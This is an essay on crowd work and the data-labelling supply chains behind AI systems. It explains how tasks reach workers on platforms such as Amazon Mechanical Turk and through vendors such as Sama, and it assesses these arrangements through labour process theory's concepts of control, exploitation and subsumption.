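# Crowd work and the global supply chains of data labour: the labour process critique

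## What crowd work is and how a labelling job reaches a worker

Crowd work is paid work that clients offer over an online platform to a large, dispersed pool of people. Much of it comes as microtasks, jobs that take seconds or minutes, such as marking the cars in one photograph. A worker may earn a few cents for each. AI developers buy a lot of this labour because their systems learn from examples that people have produced, labelled or rated. Producing, labelling or rating these examples is called data work, whether people do it on a platform or in an office. The work often passes through several firms before it reaches a worker, and many of the workers live in countries such as Kenya, India, the Philippines and Venezuela. Sociologists of work, chiefly followers of a Marxist tradition called labour process theory, have argued that firms control and exploit these workers.

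Crowd work and data work overlap but are not the same. Crowd work includes tasks that are not data work, such as filling in a psychologist's survey on a platform, and some data work is done by salaried annotators, for example in a Nairobi office, rather than by crowd workers. Studies also define the terms differently. *A Typology of Crowdwork Platforms* (Howcroft and Bergvall-Kåreborn, 2019) uses "crowdwork" broadly and sorts it into four types: online tasks, professional freelancing, asset-based services such as Uber and Airbnb, and "playbour", which is unpaid creative work that a client initiates. Data labour on platforms sits mostly among the online tasks. *A typology of artificial intelligence data work* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2024) has a much narrower scope, limited to the preparation and evaluation of datasets and model outputs. It excludes social media moderators whose decisions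 never feed an AI system. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from the German development agency GIZ, counts content moderation as data work. A pay or headcount figure from one study can therefore cover people whom another study omits.

### Why machine learning needs the work

A machine-learning model is, roughly, a very large set of adjustable numbers. In supervised learning, engineers give the model an input, compare its output with the answer a person has supplied, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. For example, training software to tell pedestrians from cyclists requires many street scenes in which someone has already labelled the pedestrians and cyclists.

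Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes how people contribute after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples labelled by annotators to learn to tell good responses from bad ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses the rankings to train the model to give the kind of answer people preferred.

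The tasks vary. Image labelling can mean drawing a rectangle around a car, tracing its exact edges, marking the joints of a moving body, or tagging objects in the three-dimensional point clouds that laser scanners produce. Transcription means typing out a recording or correcting a machine's attempt at it. For language models, workers write example answers and rank answers, and some of this work now goes to highly paid specialists such as doctors and lawyers. Moderation means judging whether a text or picture is violent, sexual or otherwise unacceptable, to remove it or to train a filter to remove similar material.

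*The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) groups platform tasks by function. Workers prepare data before training, verify a trained system's output, and sometimes impersonate the system, doing by hand what customers believe is automated. Verification helps sustain demand for this labour after a model is deployed. The model receives inputs unlike its training data and performs worse on them, so the developer needs new labels.

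Software now does part of the labelling too. Sama, an outsourcing company with offices in East Africa, told clients that machine assistance made its process two to four times as efficient. A 2023 Swiss study, cited in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, estimated that up to 46% of workers on Amazon's platform were themselves using AI models to complete their tasks.

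### How many people do it

Official statistics are little help in counting crowd workers. Labour force surveys tend to group online workers with day labourers and the self-employed, and platforms rarely publish detailed figures. Most writers cite the World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023), which estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers, or 4.4 to 12.5% of the world's labour force. The range is so wide because the low and high estimates come from different methods.

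The World Bank team based its low figure on registered accounts. About 60% of the platforms had public account totals, and the team estimated the rest from web traffic. It then divided the total by 1.83, the average number of platforms on which a worker had signed up. The result was 154 million people, many of whom had done little or nothing since registering. The team's estimate of active workers is 52 million in one passage and 60 million in another.

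The high figure is based on an online survey in 17 low- and middle-income countries in mid-2022. Internet users who accidentally landed on dormant web addresses could answer a questionnaire, and 956 of the 7,015 who completed it had done some online gig work in the previous twelve months. The team scaled this up using each country's internet population and regional traffic to gig platforms, then added about 22 million people for the United States from older research.

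Part of the gap comes from China, which the traffic data largely missed; without China, the survey total drops to 283 million. Another part comes from the survey's broad definition, which includes some 106 million people who worked under ten hours a week and earned less than a quarter of their income from gigs. The survey method also tends to over-represent young, male and educated people. When the team checked its results for Vietnam and the Philippines against estimates built on Vietnam's labour force survey, its figures for all gig workers were more than four times as high, which is a good reason to treat 435 million as a ceiling.

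Both figures include freelance designers, translators and programmers, so neither is a count of data workers. The sociologist Casilli (2023) pointed out in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* that the World Bank range covers both freelancing and microtasks. The misreading is still common. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, for example, presents the range as the number of "data laborers". An earlier World Bank study estimated that microwork made up only about $0.1 billion of the $2 billion that clients spent on online outsourcing in 2013. That estimate dates from well before the language model boom, but it suggests that much of the total may have nothing to do with AI.

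Newer counts are narrower. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) counts 200,000 "earning opportunities" in the United States in 2024, after adjusting for people who work on several platforms. The data vendor Scale AI hosts the study on its website. GIZ writes of "millions" of workers worldwide, which is probably about as precise as the evidence allows.

### Three ways to buy data work

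An AI developer that wants labels can post the tasks on an open microtask platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Microworkers or Clickworker. Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005, originally to label data for its own store, and closed it on 30 September 2026. An undated Amazon figure put its workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries. Kauffman, who began working there in 2015, recalls surveys, data collection, AI training, moderation and government work in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026). The client on such a platform, called the requester, gets a huge workforce cheaply and at short notice, but has to design the tasks, write the training material and check the results itself. The workers rarely have any special preparation.

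The developer can instead hire a managed vendor, a company that does the whole job with its own employees, usually in an office. Examples are Sama and CloudFactory, which has a workforce in Nepal. Muldoon and colleagues visited three centres of one such company in Kenya and Uganda in 2023. They found that vendors cost more than platforms but offered closer supervision, better data security and someone to talk to when the instructions were inadequate. A client may also split its work among several vendors, rank them and reward the best.

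Remotasks and Outlier, both created by Scale AI, use a hybrid arrangement. The vendor sells finished data to the developer, as Sama does, but independent contractors do the labelling on a platform the vendor owns. These contractors may never learn who the client is. Some Kenyan workers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned it, and their projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst".

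Muldoon and colleagues' typology has six boxes, since it also takes in general outsourcing companies and the developers' own operations:

| Who organises the work | Self-employed crowd workers | Employees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside firm with many kinds of work | Generalist platform (Mechanical Turk, Microworkers) | General outsourcing company |
| Outside firm specialising in AI data | AI data platform (Appen, Playment) | AI data outsourcing company (Sama, CloudFactory) |
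| The AI developer | Internal platform (Microsoft's UHRS) | In-house data staff |

These are ideal types, and real projects mix them. A developer might run a pilot with its own staff and then send most of the data to a vendor. Even internal platforms can use outside workers. The people who label data on Microsoft's internal platform come through outside suppliers and are not Microsoft employees.

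### One job, from instructions to payment

Suppose a company building driver-assistance software has 10,000 street photographs and wants every cyclist outlined. Its engineers first write instructions, which are hard to get right because they must cover unclear cases, such as a person pushing a bicycle or a reflection in a shop window. On an open platform the requester has to foresee such cases, but at a managed vendor the checkers can refer them to the client, who amends the instructions.

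The job then has to be divided into tasks. On Mechanical Turk, the requester might make each photograph one task and set its price, its time limit and the number of workers who should answer it independently. Amazon called each task a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT.

A requester on Amazon Mechanical Turk could restrict its tasks to workers with particular qualifications, including the Masters status that Amazon granted using a statistical model. According to the platform's *FAQs*, the model used approval rates, time on the platform and variety of work, and workers could not apply for the status. Dedicated data platforms often make newcomers take courses and tests before they can work, usually without pay. Sama trained its employees and recorded each person's skills so that it could staff large projects quickly.

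A Mechanical Turk worker chose from a list of tasks she qualified for. Accepting a task started a timer, and if it ran out before she finished, the task went back on the list for someone else. Other platforms feed tasks into a queue by rules that workers cannot see, and the tasks can appear at any hour. One Remotasks annotator in Kenya made a habit of waking every few hours at night to check for them.

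Some of the answers workers send back are wrong, and requesters and vendors have three main ways of finding out which. One is to hide test questions among the real ones, such as photographs for which an expert has already drawn the correct outline. The trade calls these "gold" or "ground truth". If the questions are yes-or-no, a worker who clicked at random would get ten hidden tests all right about once in a thousand tries.

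They can also give the same photograph to several workers and compare the answers. If each of three workers is right 90% of the time about whether a picture contains a cyclist, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 97% of the time, for three times the pay. The method is less reliable when workers tend to make the same mistakes. On the shop-window reflection, for example, most workers may give the same wrong answer, and the one who read the instructions carefully will look like the bad worker.

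The remaining method is to have a person review the work. Sama employed quality analysts, many of them former annotators on slightly higher pay, with supervisors above them. Every project Muldoon and colleagues saw there had to reach at least 95% accuracy, and some self-driving clients wanted 98 or 99%. Clients also ran their own audits.

Arrangements differ in how they handle bad answers. A client could send a faulty batch back to Sama, whose staff did it again. On Mechanical Turk, the requester had up to 30 days to approve or reject each answer, and the worker got nothing for a rejected one. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, requesters promised not to reject work "without good cause". But Amazon disclaimed any responsibility for settling disputes, and a worker who objected could only write to the requester, who might not read the message. The same agreement gave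 the requester ownership of the answer as soon as the worker had performed the task, so a requester could apparently refuse to pay for an outline and still own it.

Once work was approved, the money went into the worker's account. New workers had to wait at least ten days from their first submission before they could draw on it. Americans could take their earnings as a bank transfer or an Amazon gift card. Workers elsewhere could take a gift card or, if eligible, a transfer to a bank account in the United States.

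It is not obvious who the boss is in these arrangements. Amazon called its site a "venue" and the workers independent contractors, but it capped how many tasks a person could do in a day and decided who got Masters status. The requester set the price and judged the result without employing anyone. A manager in Nairobi gives orders in the ordinary way, but the orders follow a standard that a client abroad has written into the contract. The question is whether these arrangements amount to control and exploitation of the workers, and if so, by whom: the requester, the platform, the vendor, or the lead firm, meaning the company at the buying end of the chain that sets price, quality and deadlines for the rest. Neither bad pay nor the freedom to log off would settle this. The answer depends largely on what "control" and "exploitation" mean, and labour process theory defines both fairly precisely.

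## Labour process theory and what it means by control and exploitation

When an outsourcing company hires an annotator, the contract can fix her hours and wage, but it can hardly specify how carefully she traces each cyclist in an image or how fast she works when the supervisor leaves the room. Labour process theory starts from this gap between the time an employer pays for and the work it gets. Labour process theorists mostly use "control" to mean whatever employers do to close the gap. "Exploitation" is a separate idea, about who gets the proceeds of the work. Both ideas come from Karl Marx, although later writers kept far more of his account of control than of his account of value.

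### Labour power and labour

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx distinguished labour power from labour. Labour power is the capacity to work, which includes all the mental and physical abilities a person uses to produce something useful. Labour is the work actually done. An employer buys the capacity for a period, at a price agreed beforehand, and then has to turn it into work. Marx added that workers are usually paid after they have done the work, so in effect they lend to their employer. Mechanical Turk workers waiting for a requester's approval were in much the same position.

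In Marx's account, workers sell their capacity to work because they are free in two senses. Unlike slaves, they own themselves and can choose a buyer. They are also "free" of land, tools and materials, so they have nothing else to sell. No particular employer can force them to work, but they have to find some employer.

As the sociologist Chris Smith explains in *Rediscovery of the Labour Process*, an employer can obtain labour power only through the person who has it, and that person has her own views about how hard to work. The two sides never permanently settle how much effort a wage buys, because competition, new machinery and bargaining keep changing the terms. Writers in the tradition call this the indeterminacy of labour. It gives every employer a continuing reason to seek control, though that control is never complete. Employers and workers have opposed interests in the pace of work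 even when the manager is kind and the worker is contented.

Smith's long list of the means of control includes machinery, bureaucratic rules, norms of joint interest and even self-management. That breadth is a weakness as well as a strength. If self-management counts as control, it is hard to imagine a workplace without control, and saying only that a firm controls its workers is not very informative. It is more useful to ask who decides how to do the task, how closely anyone checks, and what happens to a worker who does it differently.

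### Where the surplus comes from

Marx explained profit with the example of a cotton spinner. Her labour power costs three shillings a day, the price of the food, housing and other goods she needs, which take six hours of labour to produce. After six hours of spinning, her yarn is worth fifteen shillings, exactly what the capitalist has spent on cotton, wear of the spindle and her wage. But he has bought her labour power for the whole day, so she works twelve hours and spins twice as much. The cotton and spindle wear now cost him twenty-four shillings and her wage is still three, while the yarn sells for thirty. He keeps the remaining three shillings, which Marx called surplus value.

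Exploitation in Marx's sense is different from fraud or low pay. It occurs even when every commodity, including labour power, sells at its full value, and Marx wrote that the arrangement was "by no means an injury to the seller". Measured by the surplus relative to the wage, a doctor who earns $100 an hour for work that brings a vendor $250 is more exploited than a labeller who earns $1.50 for work that brings in $3.

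In an invented example, the labeller works eight hours a day for $12 and labels 40 photographs an hour. Each photograph brings the vendor 7.5 cents after the cost of computers, software and electricity, so she adds $3 of value an hour, or $24 a day. She adds as much as her wage in the first four hours and produces a surplus of $12 in the other four. Marx called the ratio of surplus to wages the rate of surplus value, which here is 100%.

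| The working day | Value added | Wage | Surplus | Rate of surplus value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 hours, 40 photographs an hour | $24 | $12 | $12 | 100% |
| 10 hours, same daily wage | $30 | $12 | $18 | 150% |
| 10 hours, same hourly wage | $30 | $15 | $15 | 100% |
| 8 hours, 50 photographs an hour, same daily wage | $30 | $12 | $18 | 150% |
| 8 hours, 40 photographs an hour, living costs and wage down by a quarter | $24 | $9 | $15 | 167% |

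The vendor gains as much from two more hours as from ten more photographs an hour, so an employer who reaches a legal limit on the working day can try to raise the pace instead. If the vendor pays for the extra hours, the rate stays at 100%, but the vendor still gains $3. The same happens if the vendor pays 3.75 cents a photograph instead of a daily wage. At 50 photographs an hour, the worker earns $15, the vendor keeps $15, and the worker has her own reason to hurry. Marx thought that beyond a certain point no wage could make up for the wear on the worker.

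Suppose that new software, rather than greater effort, lets her label 80 photographs an hour. The first vendor to have the software can sell twice as many photographs at close to the old price. Once its rivals have it too, competition pushes the price towards 3.75 cents, and her day again adds about $24. According to Marx, employers gain lastingly when better methods make the things workers live on cheaper, so that wages can fall without workers getting poorer, as in the last row of the table. He called this gain relative surplus value, which comes from shortening the part of the day in which workers earn their keep, and he called the surplus from a longer day absolute surplus value.

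The rate of surplus value measures the surplus against wages alone, whereas the rate of profit measures it against the whole outlay. Marx imagined a capitalist who spends £400 on materials and machinery and £100 on wages, and gains a surplus of £100. The rate of surplus value is 100%, but the rate of profit is 20%. The surplus also has to cover rent and interest, so a vendor's thin profits do not show that its workers produce little surplus. The 7.5 cents is a negotiated price, and a client that bargains it down to 6 cents takes part of the surplus that the vendor would otherwise have kept.

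### Formal and real subsumption

Marx called the process by which capital takes command of work "subsumption", and he distinguished two degrees of it in the manuscripts published as *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864*. In formal subsumption, an employer takes over an existing way of working. A peasant who becomes a day labourer ploughs as he did before, but a farmer now directs him, owns the crop and makes him work longer. Marx held that the method stays the same even if the work becomes harder and steadier. In real subsumption, the employer changes the method by dividing tasks, bringing in machinery, applying science and working on a large scale. Giladi (2024) explains in *The Emergence of Marx's Concept of Subsumption* that formal subsumption turns people into wage workers, while real subsumption changes their labour.

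If an agency puts a freelance translator on a salary but lets her translate in her own way, the subsumption of her labour is formal. It becomes real if the agency then cuts its documents into single sentences, has software draft each one and gives her the drafts to correct. Marx tied formal subsumption to absolute surplus value, since an employer who leaves the method alone can gain mainly by extending working hours. He tied real subsumption to relative surplus value.

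Marx also described two arrangements that fall short of even formal subsumption. A moneylender may advance materials to a peasant producer and take the proceeds as interest. A merchant may place orders with people working at home, perhaps supplying the raw material, then collect and sell what they make. In both cases the producers still run their own work. Yet Marx called the moneylender's interest another name for surplus value, so by his account exploitation can occur without control over how people work.

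This makes the theory awkward to apply to microtasks. A crowd worker who uses her own laptop and is paid for each accepted answer looks, at least on paper, like the home producer selling to a merchant. To show that a platform or requester controls her labour process, a critic needs evidence that it directs the work as well as buying the result.

### Braverman on planning and doing

Marxists after Marx wrote surprisingly little about the organisation of work. Harry Braverman, an American publisher who had been a coppersmith and steelworker, revived the subject with *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He started from a contradiction in the literature on occupations, where writers kept saying that modern work demanded more education and some of them also said that it was becoming mindless. He concluded that both things were happening, but to different workers.

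Part of his explanation is about cost. The English mathematician Charles Babbage had pointed out in 1832 that an employer who divides a job can buy exactly the skill that each part requires. Suppose a day's job contains one hour of work that needs a $10-an-hour specialist and seven hours that anyone could do for $2 an hour. Hiring the specialist for the whole day would cost $80, while splitting the job would cost $24. Adam Smith had defended the division of labour mainly because people get faster at what they repeat, but Babbage's employer saves money even if nobody gets faster.

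Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management", wanted managers to collect skilled workers' unwritten knowledge. Braverman reduced Taylor's system of control to three principles. Managers separate the work from the workers' craft knowledge, take planning away from the people who do the work, and then use their monopoly of knowledge to prescribe each step. Workers who understand the whole job can judge how long it should take and are hard to replace. Once managers have written the job down as rules, they can replace one worker with another.

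Readers called this the deskilling thesis, though the sociologist John Bellamy Foster points out in his introduction to the 1998 edition that Braverman did not use the term. Braverman also did not claim that the average level of skill was falling. He accepted that production contained more science than before, but argued that engineers and managers gained this knowledge while most workers lost their old crafts and got little in return. He did not blame machines as such. He observed that a modern pin-making machine had reunited all the operations that Adam Smith's pin-makers divided among themselves. A group of workers could in principle design, repair and run such machines together, and Braverman thought that economic arrangements, more than technical necessity, prevented it.

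The evidence on skill is mixed. Foster cites a US study that found jobs with little control over the work grew during the 1960s while highly autonomous jobs declined. Smith cites a 2013 review by the sociologist Duncan Gallie that found strong survey evidence of rising skills. Gallie also found that more skilled workers did not necessarily gain more influence over their jobs, so his review somewhat supports Braverman on control but counts against him on skill. Smith thinks the deskilling thesis fits Britain and the United States better than countries with strong apprenticeships, and he treats deskilling as one tendency among several. Foster replies that the tendency is always present, even where other forces offset it, which may be true but makes the claim very hard to refute.

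The separation of planning from doing has recently reached managers too. In an issue of the Marxist journal New Proposals (2026) marking the book's fiftieth anniversary, Satomi Mikamoto discusses production-planning software in Japanese food manufacturing. She regards AI as real subsumption itself and doubts that workers could simply take over such systems and use them for other ends, because the knowledge built into them would also have to change.

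### Control without a foreman

In *Industry and Labour* (1977), the economist Andrew Friedman argued that employers often want workers to have some discretion, whereas Braverman's account implies that they should generally want workers who decide as little as possible. Friedman contrasted direct control, in which managers supervise closely, threaten penalties and leave workers little discretion, with responsible autonomy, in which they give workers status, security and some freedom in the hope of winning their loyalty. Both have drawbacks. Closely supervised workers may do exactly what the instructions require while an unforeseen problem ruins the batch. Workers with autonomy may come to expect it, which makes it hard for managers to withdraw when sales fall. Friedman thought large firms tended to give autonomy to the central workers they most needed to keep, and to use direct control on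 peripheral ones.

In *Contested Terrain* (1979), the American economist Richard Edwards argued that control requires an employer to direct the work, evaluate it, and reward or discipline the worker. He distinguished three types of control. In simple control, a boss does all this in person, as in a small workshop. In technical control, machinery sets the task and the speed, as on an assembly line. In bureaucratic control, written rules, job grades and promotion ladders replace many of the boss's personal decisions. These types can overlap in one office. An annotation team, for example, might have a supervisor walking the floor, a screen that times every image and a pay scale tied to accuracy.

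Edwards also argued that workers' resistance pushed employers from one system of control to another. For example, the assembly line meant that foremen no longer had to hurry people along, but it also allowed a few strikers to stop a whole factory. According to Smith, later researchers have largely given up the idea that each system replaces the last, and they expect to find several side by side.

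Michael Burawoy asked why workers work as hard as they do, whereas most of his predecessors had asked why they don't work harder. *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) describes his time working in a Chicago machine shop that another sociologist, Donald Roy, had studied thirty years earlier. Operators there earned a bonus if they produced more than a set amount. They made a game of this, which they called "making out", using their own tricks and timing to beat the target without going so far above it that management would raise it. The game passed the time and earned them respect. Burawoy argued that workers can't play a game and dispute its rules at the same time, so by playing, the operators helped to produce the surplus and stopped noticing that they did.

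A job can have points and bonuses without producing this kind of consent. Smith stresses that the Chicago operators had a union, collective bargaining and a ladder of better jobs inside the company. Burawoy called such a regime "hegemonic", meaning that managers relied more on agreement than on fear. Under what he called "despotic" regimes, workers have no union or welfare state to protect them, and are disciplined mainly by their dependence on the next wage. On-screen behaviour may look the same whether a worker is chasing a bonus to pay the rent or enjoying the game.

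### The core theory, and exploitation without Marx's theory of value

By the late 1980s researchers were using "labour process" for many things, including studies of workers' identities that had little to do with profit or wages. Paul Thompson, a British sociologist, responded in 1990 with a "core theory" intended to hold the field together. Gandini, in *Labour Process Theory and the Gig Economy*, summarises it in four principles:

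1. Labour has a particular function in the accumulation of capital, and researchers should study it at the "point of production", the place where the work happens.
2. Skill matters to how that production works.
3. An employer must control the labour process in order to turn labour power into a commodity or service.
4. The relation between capital and labour is structurally antagonistic, so researchers should expect to find resistance, autonomy and consent.

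Thompson made a weaker claim about skill than Braverman did. He argued that competition forces firms to keep changing how they produce, and that these changes may raise skills in one workplace and lower them in another. He also did not predict revolution. Paul Edwards, a British researcher (not the Edwards who developed the theory of simple and technical control), had already argued in 1986 that one could accept that employers and workers are in conflict without expecting a revolution.

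The core theory also drops Marx's labour theory of value, which holds that the value of a commodity depends on the labour time socially necessary to make it. According to Gandini, proponents of the core theory find this doctrine too limited, empirically and conceptually, to explain relations at work. Economists had long objected on more technical grounds that prices are not proportional to labour time when some industries use far more machinery per worker than others.

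The concept of control still holds after the change, because the employer's problem arises from the open-ended contract, whatever determines prices. Exploitation is harder to establish. The labeller's $12 surplus remains, since it is only the value added minus the wage, but there is no longer an argument that her labour created all of it. The vendor can say that its software, client contacts and investors' money created some of the $12, and subtraction alone cannot disprove this.

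In a 1979 article, *The Labor Theory of Value and the Concept of Exploitation*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that workers make the product whether or not their labour determines its value. Capitalists, as owners, make none of it but receive part of its value. This account of exploitation doesn't need a theory of prices, but it does need a reason why supplying the software and the money does not entitle an owner to a share. That depends on whether the ownership is just, which pay records can't settle.

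Another approach emphasises the exploiter's dependence on the workers. In *Class Counts* (1997), the sociologist Erik Olin Wright set three conditions for exploitation: the owners are better off because the workers are worse off, this depends on excluding the workers from productive resources, and the owners gain by appropriating the fruits of the workers' labour. The last condition separates exploitation from other kinds of oppression. People who drive others off their land may be glad to see them disappear, but an exploiter would lose income if the workers disappeared. This definition suits data work fairly well because it draws attention to who owns the software, the client accounts and the finished dataset.

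Economists use "exploitation" in another sense, to mean pay below what a worker adds to the employer's revenue. This can happen under monopsony, where a buyer of labour can cut pay without losing most of its workers. An advantage of this definition is that researchers can try to measure it. But a perfectly competitive labour market would have no exploitation of this kind, even though Marx's spinner would still work half the day for someone else. Evidence about how competitive a labour market is therefore neither proves nor refutes the Marxist claim.

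None of these definitions requires that the worker would be better off without the job. An annotator in Venezuela may have no other offer that comes close and still be exploited by Wright's definition, which was partly meant to cover workers who lack alternatives. Evidence that data work pays better than other local jobs therefore doesn't rebut the charge of exploitation. It rebuts the charge that the work leaves annotators worse off, which is often the more urgent concern for them.

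Some Marxists think Thompson gave up too much. The editors of the New Proposals issue object to treating labour process theory as what the sociologist Stephen Ackroyd called a neutral "normal science", and want research that helps workers find the weak points in production. This dispute is largely about the purpose of research. A researcher can show that a vendor timed every click without deciding whether the finding should serve scholarship or help workers strike.

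### The power to leave

An employer who gets enough effort from a worker can still lose her to another job. Smith therefore argues that labour power is indeterminate in two ways. "Effort power" concerns how much work an employer gets for the wage, which had been the tradition's main subject. "Mobility power" concerns where a worker sells her labour. Neither side can be sure the employment will last, since she may leave or the firm may dismiss her.

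Effort and mobility affect each other. A worker with another offer can refuse a faster pace, and a manager who wants to keep her may ease the pace, raise her pay or promise a promotion. Employers can also make leaving harder through notice periods and minimum terms of service. Smith's research on China examined what he calls the dormitory labour regime, in which export factories house their workers, who then depend on the same company for their job and their housing.

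If managers have reduced a job to a page of rules, it takes little skill, and they lose little when someone quits. High turnover may then be a sign that workers have no better way to protest and that the firm does not need to care. Employers can move too. Smith notes that money crosses borders more easily than people do, and that firms can win concessions by threatening to take the work to another country.

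Smith's addition helps answer a common defence of platform work, that it gives workers flexibility. A worker who can log off at any moment has some say over her hours, but her mobility power depends on whether she can earn a comparable living elsewhere, and being able to log off doesn't change that.

### Craft, resistance and work outside the workplace

The best-known criticism of Braverman is that he romanticised the old crafts. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes that he addressed this in his own introduction. He admitted that he had enjoyed working as a craftsman and resented what happened to the trades. But he said that he had always been "a modernizer" in arguments among craftsmen, and that he longed for a future age in which workers would command modern science and engineering as craftsmen had once commanded their tools.

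That answers the charge of sentimentality well, but it is a weaker answer to the feminist criticism that Smith reports. Cynthia Cockburn, who studied printers, showed how closely their idea of skill was tied to being men, and Jill Rubery argued that organised workers had helped divide the labour market to protect their position. A job was therefore "skilled" partly because its holders had kept other people out. Conversely, low pay and the term "unskilled" in data labelling may reflect the workers' weak bargaining power rather than how little judgement the task takes.

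Critics also say that Braverman described what managers planned and left out how workers responded. Foster replies that Braverman deliberately limited the book's scope, and the economist Paul Sweezy had said so in his foreword to the first edition. This is a fair defence of Braverman, but it does not fully answer the criticism of his theory. If Friedman and Richard Edwards were right that employers change their methods in response to resistance, an account that omits resistance also misdescribes what managers do. Most later work has accepted this point, which is why Thompson included his fourth principle.

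The most important objection to applying labour process theory to crowd work is that the theory developed around waged employees with a boss and a workplace. Thompson and Smith conceded in 2009 that others saw their field as focused on the waged workplace and less equipped for informal or unpaid work. This limitation is serious in the poorer countries where much data work is done, because in many of them self-employment is the usual form of work outside formal jobs.

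Smith replies that factories never fully replaced home-based work under capitalism. Firms still send work out to people's homes, and the internet lets them do it across borders and time zones. Gandini goes further and argues that a platform can itself be the point of production. He describes it as both a market intermediary and a "shadow employer" that turns clients' demands into orders and uses ratings to supervise the workers who carry them out.

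Gandini also separates this argument from a rival Marxist approach called "digital labour", whose proponents argue that social media companies exploit their ordinary users because the users' posts are unpaid work. That approach relies on the labour theory of value, which Thompson rejected. Gandini thinks it is of little use for studying platform workers, who are in a paid relation with capital even if some of their time goes unpaid. He thinks researchers should instead study how the platform organises the work that people do for money.

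## How the theory has been applied to crowd work platforms

The first researchers to apply these ideas to crowd work focused on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *Amazon Mechanical Turk and the commodification of labour*, Bergvall-Kåreborn and Howcroft (2014) argued that the site gave companies cheap labour without the social protection or moral obligation that normally comes with employing people. In *Crowd employment platforms* (2014), they described Amazon as a broker "mediating and selling work capacity" and quoted its founder, Jeff Bezos, who had promoted the service in 2006 as "human-as-a-service".

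In Marx's account every wage worker sells their labour power, so "commodification" on Mechanical Turk must refer to a change in the terms of the sale. A vendor that employs an annotator by the month pays her while she reads the instructions, waits for the next batch or redoes a bad one. A requester on Mechanical Turk paid only for approved answers, so the worker was not paid for any of that time. Howcroft and Bergvall-Kåreborn put most weight on this transfer of cost and risk to the worker. Amazon's own terms, which ruled out holiday pay, sick leave and compensation for injury, support their emphasis.

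The transfer also made work for requesters, because a careless worker could spoil a dataset, even though a slow one cost them little. Managing the crowd could take enough effort to cancel out the savings, and firms such as CrowdFlower sold this service to large clients. The indeterminacy of labour therefore persisted without the wage, mostly as a problem of quality.

### How the site's design divided and cheapened work

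Ellmer (2015), in *The Digital Division of Labor*, examined how the features of Amazon Mechanical Turk affected workers. Requesters sometimes wrote incomplete instructions or set too short a time limit. A requester with hundreds of workers had little reason to reply to a complaint about a rejection, because the time spent reading it cost more than the task. Each rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which other requesters used to decide who could do their tasks. Because Amazon then paid cash only to workers in the United States and India, people with very different living costs competed for the same tasks.

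Ellmer saw crowd work as a revival of Taylorism in which requesters did the planning. But Taylor's managers watched the work, while workers on Mechanical Turk supervised themselves under pressure from a timer and the threat of having their work rejected.

Ellmer's claim that Mechanical Turk deskilled work is harder to accept as it stands. Deskilling requires an earlier, more skilled version of the job. That is plausible for audio transcription, where a typist might once have handled a whole recording. But Amazon built the site to find duplicate product pages in its store, which had never been skilled work. Babbage's point about cost fits better, because it applies whether or not anyone used to do the whole job. Ellmer also mentions that workers often needed long, unpaid self-training to tell good tasks from bad ones, so finding decent work could take more skill than doing it.

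Ellmer was more speculative about Masters status, a qualification that Amazon itself awarded to workers. He suggested that it held prices down, since workers who hoped to qualify would accept badly paid tasks. He had no data on this, and Amazon's incentives were mixed. Amazon charged requesters a fee of 25% for Masters and 20% for other workers, and a percentage fee brings in more when prices are high.

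Researchers who study interfaces have since taken up the idea that interface design distributes power. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) works towards a labour process theory for human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.

### Is the platform the workplace?

Ellmer's analysis raises a difficulty for Gandini's claim in *Labour Process Theory and the Gig Economy* that a platform is itself the point of production. Gandini starts from the factory, which brings work under one authority in one bounded place. He argues that a gig worker who logs in does something like clocking in, and that the platform then has four functions. It turns clients' demand into orders, determines which tasks she does and when, sets her pay "directly or indirectly", and controls how she performs, again directly or indirectly. Because client and worker can deal with each other only through the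 platform, he argues, their relation becomes one of production.

Uber fits this description closely. Mechanical Turk fits it less well:

| Function | Uber | Mechanical Turk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turning demand into orders | The app sends a ride request to a driver | The site listed requesters' tasks |
| Determining the task | The driver can accept or decline | The requester designed it and the worker chose it |
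| Setting pay | Uber's software sets the fare | The requester set the price and paid Amazon a fee |
| Checking performance | Passengers give ratings, and a low average can cost a driver access | The requester approved or rejected the answer, and Amazon kept the score |

Gandini knows that clients set the price on Mechanical Turk and uses "indirectly" to cover such cases, but the word is too broad. The owner of a market hall also sets the opening hours, charges for stalls and can ban a trader, but this does not make him the traders' employer. In Ellmer's account, Amazon controlled the infrastructure, while requesters controlled the labour process through task design, access, time limits, pay and rejection. Howcroft and Bergvall-Kåreborn, by contrast, wrote that Amazon entirely determined the site's operating practices, which seems wrong for the tasks themselves.

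Richard Edwards divided control of work into direction, evaluation and discipline. On Mechanical Turk, requesters directed and evaluated the work, but discipline was shared, because Amazon's record carried one requester's judgement to all the others. Without that record, a requester who rejected a task could only have refused to pay for it. Suppose a worker has exactly the 95% approval rate that many requesters demand, and one of them rejects a three-cent task. She then needs 19 further approvals to get back to 95%, however many tasks she has already done. Until then, she can't take work from any requester who uses that threshold.

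This supports a narrower version of Gandini's claim. Amazon gave many separate buyers a power over access to work similar to a single employer's, but left them to direct the work themselves. Gandini's argument needs much less qualification on a vendor's own platform, such as Remotasks.

Gandini's argument about emotional labour has little bearing on microtasks. He argues that ratings oblige gig workers to perform such labour, as when an Uber driver stays friendly to get five stars. He calls this "management by customers", a phrase the sociologists Linda Fuller and Vicki Smith had used for service work in 1991. A labeller who never meets the client has no one to perform emotional labour for, and Gandini accepts that approval rates on Mechanical Turk did not come from it, though they still worked as a reputation score.

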